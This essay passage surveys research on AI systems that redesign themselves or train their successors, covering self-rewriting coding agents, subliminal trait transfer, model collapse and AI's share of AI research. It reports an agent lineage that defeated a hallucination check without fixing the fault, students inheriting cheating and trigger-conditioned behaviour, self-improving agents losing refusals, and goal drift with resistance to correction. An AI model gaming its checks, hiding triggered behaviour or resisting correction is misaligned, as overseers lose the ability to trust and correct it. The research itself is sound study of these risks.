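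The test puts random change at a greater disadvantage than evolution usually does. If the unit tests had given credit for partial repairs, as Avida did for simpler functions, selection could have kept each correct fix until a random edit produced the next. The task is also a standard exercise, and the model's training data probably included thousands of examples of programmers correcting misnamed variables.

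Lehman and colleagues had the model edit Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots, which its training data did not include. The search started from simple handwritten designs, and an evolutionary program saved the best robots of many different shapes. This produced hundreds of thousands of working examples. The researchers then trained new models on those examples, so one model's edits became training data for its successors.

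Informed edits have a drawback that a test of bug repair cannot reveal. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a language model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a variant, then a variant of that, and so on for 300 steps. They removed selection by accepting every valid edit. For comparison, they ran chains in which each step replaced a random piece of the program with another random piece. They counted distinct programs and also distinct structures, which ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

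Random chains passed through about 143 structures. The median chain written by the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, passed through about 10, and 87% of the model's chains passed through fewer than 20. Some ended up alternating between two programs indefinitely.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", the model's chains averaged 140 structures, almost as many as the random ones, but the average was 1.7 when they asked for a program with "a small mutation applied". Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept one structure for all 300 steps, while a version of GPT-5 Mini that reasons before answering reached as many as 225 structures, more than random editing did. The comparison between models used only four requests each, without repeats.

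These counts don't show that random edits improve programs faster, because Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure what the programs did or how well they did it. Their miniature programming language may also produce more repetition than Python would. But the result is relevant to lineages that one model edits repeatedly. Even without selection, the model's edits move every lineage towards the same few forms, which would leave any selection less variation to act on. The robots that inherited learning showed a milder version of the same trade-off, since they gained speed but lost variety.

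### AlphaEvolve: informed edits with selection

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a language model's edits with selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its main parts as a generator, which uses a language model to alter some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, high-ranking programs rejoin the population, and the system keeps different kinds of program alongside the top scorers. That would counteract the sameness that Gurkan and colleagues found. Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's programs cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, this was a small contribution by a machine to its own successors.

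AlphaEvolve's headline results don't show how much of the progress comes from informed edits and how much from the population. Experiments on two related systems have tested each factor separately.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared an evolutionary loop in which the model relied only on what it already knew with the same loop plus a research step. On a circle-packing problem, both versions started from a score of 0.389. The version without research reached 2.735 after ten generations, and the version with research reached 2.981 after four. On a problem about predicting the properties of molecules, the version without research improved from 0.791 to 0.797 in its first generation and then stopped improving, while the other reached 0.815 in five. Two problems are too few for a general estimate, but they suggest that being informed is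 a matter of degree, and that a better-informed editor can keep improving after a less informed one has stopped.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared versions of its system that differed in the population of programs they used. The full system keeps many programs and shows the model several of them as inspiration. Another version used a plainer evolutionary loop, and a third had no evolution and gave the model the same starting program each time. For packing 32 circles in a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result. For 26 circles, the plainer loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result. An informed editor therefore still benefits greatly from selection and a store of earlier attempts.

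### Agents that rewrite their own code

The programs AlphaEvolve edits are separate from the system that edits them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine they are the same, so an improvement in programming can also make the next improvement easier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built each agent from a language model with fixed weights and a body of Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agents can rewrite the Python but not the weights. Each round goes as follows:

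1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those that score well and have few offspring so far, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent. If it can still edit code it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

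After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made changes that human programmers would recognise as ordinary good ideas. They had given themselves tools for changing a few lines instead of rewriting whole files, and had begun attempting a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

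Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. The next table gives each version's best score on the subsets of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30% |
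| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

When the first agent wrote every edit, the programs still improved but the editor did not, and the gain on SWE-bench fell from 30 points to 19. Removing the archive reduced the gain to 3 points. Each deliberate change then had to build on the last, so one bad change hampered all later ones because the system could not return to an earlier version.

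Even in the full system, only 51% of new agents could still edit code, so about half of these deliberate redesigns destroyed the ability needed for the next one. The figure was 32.5% both when the first agent wrote every edit and when there was no archive. The higher share in the full system is the experiment's best sign that improvements build on each other, since agents that had improved themselves also produced more working offspring. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, much as the Avida lineage had to pass through a harmful mutation to reach EQU.

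These effect sizes are less certain than they appear in the table. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. One SWE-bench run took two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues checked the method's repeatability on Polyglot instead, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Gaps of 10 points or more probably reflect a real difference, but I wouldn't rely on their exact size.

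Zhang and colleagues also claim that the improvements are general, but their evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks in the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with an older Claude model, compared with 19% in the initial agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini improved the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each. Some of its changes may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

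No version of the experiment used random edits, so the rise from 20% to 50% does not show how informed changes compare with random ones. Random edits to thousands of characters of Python would probably have broken nearly every new agent, but this is an inference from a different experiment, by Lehman and colleagues, in which random edits to a much smaller program quickly failed.

In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on the language model's tendency to make things up. One lineage raised its score by defeating the check that detected this fault, without fixing the fault itself. Random mutation could have found the same solution, because selection favours whatever raises the score, but an agent that can read its own code and test records can find it with much less searching. Moser and colleagues proved that a chain of updates can keep raising a test score while true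 performance falls, and a step of that kind occurred in this lineage without anyone designing it. The archive records every change, so people could trace how it happened.

### When a good score is a poor guide to descendants

Even a score that accurately measures an agent's ability may be a poor way to choose parents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) examined complete family trees of self-rewriting agents and compared each agent's score, which had guided the choice of parents, with the best score any of its descendants achieved. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 in the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a similar system without open-ended exploration. An agent's own score therefore accounted for about 7% to 19% of the variation in its descendants' best score.

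An alternative is to score an agent together with all its descendants, dividing the number of tasks they have passed by the number they have attempted. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while another passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. The first agent does better on its own, but its combined pass rate is 32% and the second's is 64%, so the second is more likely to become a parent again.

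After Wang and colleagues excluded the results that would have made the comparison circular, the family rate correlated with the best descendant at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. With every agent counted equally, the correlations were 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.44, and 0.87 on Polyglot. The family rate clearly predicts better on Polyglot, but the strength of the evidence on SWE-bench depends on the weighting.

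Wang and colleagues also compared the three systems by starting each from the same first agent and allowing it 800 task attempts. Of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the first agent solved 24, SICA's best agent 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 34. Differences of two tasks are too small to rank the systems. The difference in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Some of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel and from abandoning weak agents early, so better prediction of descendants doesn't explain all of it.

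A longer run gives better evidence that the method works. After 8,000 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its success rate across all 500 tasks in the human-checked version of SWE-bench from 53.2% to 61.4%. On related tasks that were new to it, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about level with the 39.6% scored by a leading human-designed agent using the same language model.

Lehman and colleagues had run into the same problem four years earlier. One of their starting designs led to walking robots with high scores, but models trained on those robots adapted badly to new terrain. A selector who keeps only the current best performers can easily discard the lineage that would have improved most. Wang and colleagues studied only programming scores, but their finding is also a warning about safety tests. If an agent's own score is such a poor predictor of its descendants' programming,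 a maker's good behaviour may not reliably predict how its successors will behave.

Later work in 2026 has mostly aimed to make the changes better informed. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to turn test records into proposed improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agents rewrite that procedure too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find habits worth passing on. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two more systems. Group-Evolving Agents combines changes from separate branches of the family tree. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewing agent evolves alongside the programming agents and comments on their work before the full test.

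The evolving reviewer matters most for a lineage because the machines are then changing part of the selection process as well as the designs. That part is small, since people still choose the Polyglot tasks that follow the review.

### What people decided in every experiment

In all these experiments, people set the scoring rules, the population and the stopping point. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) notes that the experimenter can design every component of an evolutionary process inside a computer. Lenski and colleagues decided how much each logic operation was worth. Luo and colleagues held their populations at 50 robots and ended each run after 30 generations. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 new agents, and their agents could not rewrite the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

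Deciding how to score answers can be most of the work. AlphaEvolve's users have to describe the problem and, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, typically supply the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months refining what they asked for, as early results revealed constraints they had not thought to state. Counts of generations and processor-hours leave out those months because they measure only how fast a machine can improve a design once someone has worked out what counts as an improvement.

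The experiments therefore measure speed in a breeder setting, and they can't establish how much faster informed change would be in an ecosystem setting, where no one defines success. Eiben and colleagues wrote that in an experiment closer to an ecosystem, physical individuals would be born and die, the environment would at least partly determine which ones survive, and the individuals would control when they reproduce. They expected that just keeping such a population from dying out or exploding would be hard.

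The experiments with self-rewriting agents almost completely exclude changes to learned goals. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. let their agents change tools, instructions and working methods but kept the language models' weights fixed, so any goals encoded in those weights during training stayed the same across generations.

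## Experiments on whether learned goals pass to successor models

Developers often train a new model (the student) on text written by an older one (the teacher), a process called distillation. Self-rewriting agents edit only their own code, but distillation changes the student's weights, so it could pass on goals as well as skills. Nobody can read a goal directly from a network's weights, so researchers have studied traits that are easier to measure, such as a favourite animal, a tendency to cheat or a habit of refusing dangerous requests.

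### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on freely downloadable models:

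1. The researchers instruct a model to love a particular animal. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask this student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

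A second student, the control, trains on lists the same model generated without the instruction, so any consistent difference between the two students should come from the teacher's trait.

The reproduction confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger effect for politicians. When the instruction named Donald Trump, the student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But inheritance was unreliable. Some students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and a model called Ministral acquired almost no preference from any teacher. Teachers that continued chess openings instead of number lists also passed on their preferences, though usually more weakly.

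In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model passes on a tendency to cheat at chess, a trait closer to a goal than a favourite animal is. A model could win the games only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next symbols, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

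Another of their teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number lists, did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A successor can therefore inherit a behaviour together with the condition that triggers it, and a test that never includes that condition would miss the behaviour.

### Why a shared starting point matters

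In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the love of owls passed between models that came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the student takes one small enough step towards imitating the teacher, that step cannot make the student worse on the measure the teacher was trained to improve. This holds whatever data the student trains on.

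A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the reason. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, while its preference for owls depends on *a* alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* by 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. A student that learns to match those numbers must raise *a* + *b* by 0.1. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it raises both weights by 0.05. The student gains half the teacher's added preference for owls, although it saw only numbers. In a student with a different structure, *a* might not affect the preference for owls, and the same training would then leave that preference unchanged.

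The argument is similar for a real network. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the matrix that gives each weight's effect on the output. The teacher's output changes by JΔ. If the student minimises the squared error, its first step towards that output is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student either moves in the teacher's direction or, if the data contain no information about the teacher's change, does not move. Both models need the same starting weights because the calculation uses the same J for both.

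The theorem covers only the first small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the two models no longer share the same weights at the start of later steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also treats the theorem as a local result that need not hold once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

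In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much it matters that teacher and student share a start. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, which come in versions with different starting weights or training data. They looked for students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

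| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A trait can therefore pass between models that do not share a starting point, but it usually passes weakly or not at all. A company that builds each model from its predecessor's base has more reason to worry about inherited traits than one that trains on an unrelated model's output.

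### Doubts about the effect

Most of these experiments trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the trait passes on only within a range of ranks. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the original Qwen model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

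The trait also depended on the context. The students had trained with the standard message that tells Qwen its name and maker. When Nief and colleagues removed this message before asking about animals, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports part of this, since the trait did not pass on in any of three models when all the weights were trained. But Tang and colleagues saw the trait pass on when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so low-rank training cannot be the whole explanation. Calling the effect an artefact seems too strong, but it depends so heavily on training settings that these experiments cannot show how often commercial models inherit traits this way.

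Developers increasingly use a different kind of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next word. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour can still pass from teacher to student this way. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. Filtering the text would offer little protection, because the student wrote it.

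### A trait followed for ten generations

Testing whether a trait lasts takes more than one training step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and started a lineage from each. They filtered the number lists that each generation wrote and used them to train the next, up to the tenth generation.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, while the original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. Across the three lineages, the rate was 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction that love of owls had shifted the teachers' activity. In one late layer of the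 network, the tenth generation still showed about 57% of the teachers' shift.

The trait probably decayed because every generation began as a fresh copy of a base model with no special interest in owls, and had to learn the trait again from its predecessor's numbers. Restarting from the base model pulled each generation part of the way back, like the fixed target in the worked example on selection. That pull would be absent if each model continued training from its predecessor's weights, and Vo and colleagues suggest testing whether a trait could then grow stronger. They also describe an experiment by Roe and colleagues that followed seven traits through repeated training, again with a fresh start each time. The traits held steady or faded, except in a few runs where one grew stronger and the model's writing got worse.

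### Model collapse

Training on a predecessor's output can also cause unintended losses. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model in a series trains only on its predecessor's output, later models gradually lose information about the original data. They called this model collapse, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts.

Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes an unusual disease, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents that its predecessor wrote. Even if each of those documents has the correct 1-in-1,000 chance of describing the disease, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. The next model then has no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither do its successors.

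The files can all be perfect copies, so a checksum would show no errors, and nobody decides to drop the disease. This resembles genetic drift, in which rare variants vanish from small populations by chance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides limited samples. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

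*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters. In the simplest case, suppose each model estimates only one average, and training on one generation's data adds an independent error of typical size σ. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the typical error after *t* generations is σ√*t*, or 10σ after 100 generations.

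Now suppose each model trains on the original data plus everything its predecessors wrote. If all the batches are the same size, the newest makes up only a fraction 1/*t* of the total, so its error moves the estimate only 1/*t* as far. The typical error is then

σ × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

which never exceeds about 1.28σ, however long the series runs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a wider range of models in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Collapse did not occur in their experiments when the output of earlier models added to the original data instead of replacing it.

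Researchers still disagree about how far this remedy extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that found collapse even with mixed data, and a claim that accumulating data only delays collapse. Even when the error stays bounded, a model trained on a large share of machine-written text can perform worse than one trained only on real data.

These studies concern the range of a model's output, not its goals. But a habit such as refusing a rare kind of dangerous request could disappear in the same way if few of the predecessor's examples showed it. Keeping the original safety examples in every training set should help for the same reason that keeping the original data does.

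### Self-improving agents that became less safe

Agents that improve themselves can lose safety habits without training a successor. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or working procedures to perform better. Safety declined in all four cases.

The largest drop in refusals came from a programming agent's memory. The agent spent three rounds fixing faults in public software and writing down the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4% with its notes available, although none of its weights had changed. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

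A single event could also be enough to change an agent's behavior. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings and had begun granting them wrongly. Nobody had tried to corrupt the agent. It had deliberately added a lesson to its memory that turned out to be wrong.

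A change of procedure can make an agent more harmful even if the agent has learned no bad lesson. Shao and colleagues used a program that searched for better ways to organise an agent's coding work. After 20 rounds, the best procedure it had found was to write three solutions and combine them, favouring the most detailed. When the request was for harmful code, the most detailed solution tended to be the most harmful. The system was already unsafe, refusing only 36.3% of harmful requests, and under the new procedure it refused 5.6%.

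When an agent changes its own weights, the decline seems to be gradual. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked models from three families over 500 steps of self-training with two methods. Refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points in every setting, to between 70% and 75%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a decline even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Giving them experience of refusing reduced the decline but also made them refuse harmless requests.

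Agents without self-improvement also make mistakes, so a failure counts against self-improvement only if an unimproved agent avoids it. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave the same personal-assistant tasks to agents that had improved themselves and agents that had not. They tested three language models and let each self-improving agent change its instructions, memory handling or tools. The self-improved agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison. But in every comparison, they also had safety failures that the unimproved agents avoided and that a judging model traced to an earlier self-made change. The results don't show how common such failures would be in everyday use, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the self-improved agent would fail.

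Most of these changes did not alter the goals in the models' weights. In customer-service and similar tests, Shao and colleagues found no unsafe behaviour when the same models had no memory, so deleting the notes should restore the old behaviour. A successor would inherit the unsafe behaviour only if it also received the notes.

### Goals that drift during a task

An agent can also stray from its assigned goal during a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal, had them work towards an intermediate one for a while, and then tested whether they returned to the original. A strongly worded goal almost eliminated drift in a simpler setting, but not when agents had to switch between goals.

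Drift could come from the length of the text an agent has read, or from a tendency to continue a pattern of behaviour. To separate the two, the experimenters replaced the intermediate work with a long message repeating a single symbol. Drift decreased, so length alone did not explain it. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agents' own replies with repeated random sentences, drift was higher, which suggests pattern-matching.

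An agent could also pick up drift from another agent by continuing its pattern of behaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer models ran a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. They mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and they could read the record of its behaviour, they often adopted the drift. A company that hands half-finished work from an old model to a new one could create the same conditions without training either model on the other's output.

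The study adds that agents that resist drift may also resist correction by people, which fits Omohundro's argument about goal preservation.

### Redesign that repaired faults

Deliberate redesign can also make a model's behaviour safer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a test in which Claude acted as an automated researcher. Claude proposed, tested and revised training methods to correct ten common failures in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. It found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable.

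For deception, its best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60%, for example, would reach 94% in the first case and 68% in the second. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an earlier system they developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which had already reduced flattery and political bias with little human help.

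These results suggest that safety need not decline as machines take over more of the design work. The self-improving agents lost their safety habits while working towards goals such as better code, but redesign improved safety when that was the aim and researchers measured it.

Anthropic's researchers supplied that aim by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the company, which built Claude, also judged the results. To guard against methods that only raised the scores Claude could see, the researchers held back some benchmarks. They also tried the best method in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on a model more than four times as large. It did well in both tests, according to Anthropic's technical account. But the researchers did not test whether a repaired model would go on to build safe successors, or whether Claude would have chosen the same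 ten failures to repair.

### Whether checks catch inherited traits

Inspecting the training data is a poor way to detect traits passed on through number lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists by a teacher with a trait from ordinary lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The information may be spread thinly over many ordinary-looking numbers. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random but kept the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, students of small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference. The range was only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models, so checking frequencies would not be a general solution.

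Testing the student's behaviour can also miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard message from their tenth-generation models, none of 180 answers mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. The researchers then added the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the original's internal activity. Even without the message, the original then mentioned owls, in 18.9% of answers at the strongest setting. The trait was therefore still in the students' weights, even though their answers didn't show it when the message was missing.

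Internal measurements are also difficult, because researchers need to know what to look for. Vo and colleagues could build their main probe only because they had the owl-loving teachers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that training data from an altered teacher push a student's weights in a direction related to the alteration, a finding that might one day help auditors. For self-improving agents, Das and colleagues had more success by monitoring the agents' written reasoning, which reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

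Commercial models have shown the same problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours it found. It also reported that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive models, and hypothesised that improved training was the reason.

### Whether selection has acted on goals

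In all these studies someone intended one change and, in most of them, a different one came with it.

| Experiment | Intended change | Side effect | What determined which versions continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues' ten generations | Imitating number lists | Love of owls persisted | Researchers continued every lineage |
| Shumailov and colleagues' model collapse | Imitating a predecessor's output | Rare cases disappeared | Researchers continued the series |
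| Shao and colleagues' coding procedures | Better code | Fewer refusals | Coding scores, over 20 rounds |
| Anthropic's automated researcher | Fewer alignment failures | No loss of capability found | Benchmark scores |

None of these experiments let models with different learned goals compete over many generations. Vo and colleagues ran the longest series with a trait in the weights, but each model had exactly one successor, so the selection term in the Price equation was zero. In the coding experiment, procedures that scored better were more likely to survive, and refusals fell as a by-product of this selection. But the language model's weights stayed fixed, as they did in the self-rewriting agents, so its learned goals could not evolve.

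The filter in Vo and colleagues' experiment suggests how selection on a hidden trait might begin. They trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer about animals. But the share of number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across teachers. One teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so its students had little to train on and did not acquire the trait. Two teachers trained with larger add-ons mentioned owls in more than 70% of their supposed number lists, and the filter removed most of those lists. Such a filter could favour models whose traits leave no visible trace in their output if it were applied repeatedly over many competing lineages, though nobody has tested this.

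Selection would also have to overcome the trait's tendency to fade. At a loss of about 10% per generation, selection would have to raise the trait's average strength by about 11% per generation to keep it level. The requirement would be smaller in a lineage that passed on its weights directly, and it would disappear if the makers preferred successors with the trait.

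## What AI developers' records show about who designs and who selects

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to help build the next ones and have published figures on this use, though no AI company has reported a model that built its successor alone. These figures are the nearest thing to field data on machines that redesign their successors. They are easier to interpret if proposing a change, carrying it out and deciding which model to keep count as separate jobs, because a model can do almost all of one and none of another.

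### Who proposes changes and who carries them out

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure attributes to Claude only the lines that the company could trace to it. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more that includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure only who wrote the code. Engineers still supplied the goals, and ten lines that define the training reward can change a successor more than 10,000 lines that move files around.

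The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wanted better evidence of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends that Anthropic reframe its surveys of model use, ask more people and offer finer-grained answer choices.

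Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and the way to measure it. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they are weak evidence of how much faster a real training run would become.

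Anthropic's evidence on proposing changes is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad decision, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But almost any alternative has an advantage over a decision already known to be bad. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

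Anthropic has since estimated Claude's role across all its AI research. It put the share of work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the estimate uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where the AI would also find the problem and put its solution into use without human involvement.

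Leading research ordinarily means deciding what to investigate. At AL4, a person still decides that by writing the prompt, so the 26% mostly measures who chose the method and carried it out.

Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be rating error alone. But the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely someone directed the work, which Slack messages may not show, so a slightly more generous rater could produce a very different figure.

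In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The share can't have started above 1%, but the figure doesn't show how large it became or how much of the research the models did.

Models have also begun to take part in selection. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September, is its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A supervising model commonly scores the trainee's answers, and training then strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If OpenAI used older models this way, they were selecting among their successor's possible behaviours before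 there was a finished model to judge.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Having models do more of the work does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when it would do so even if a company added no more researchers or computers. Their central feedback loop has three links:

1. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms, which reach a given level of capability with less computing power.
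2. More efficient algorithms lead to a more capable model.
3. A more capable model adds to the research effort.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one. If it is below 1, the improvements shrink and the acceleration fades.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first elasticity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the second at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that estimate, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop can sustain itself only if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

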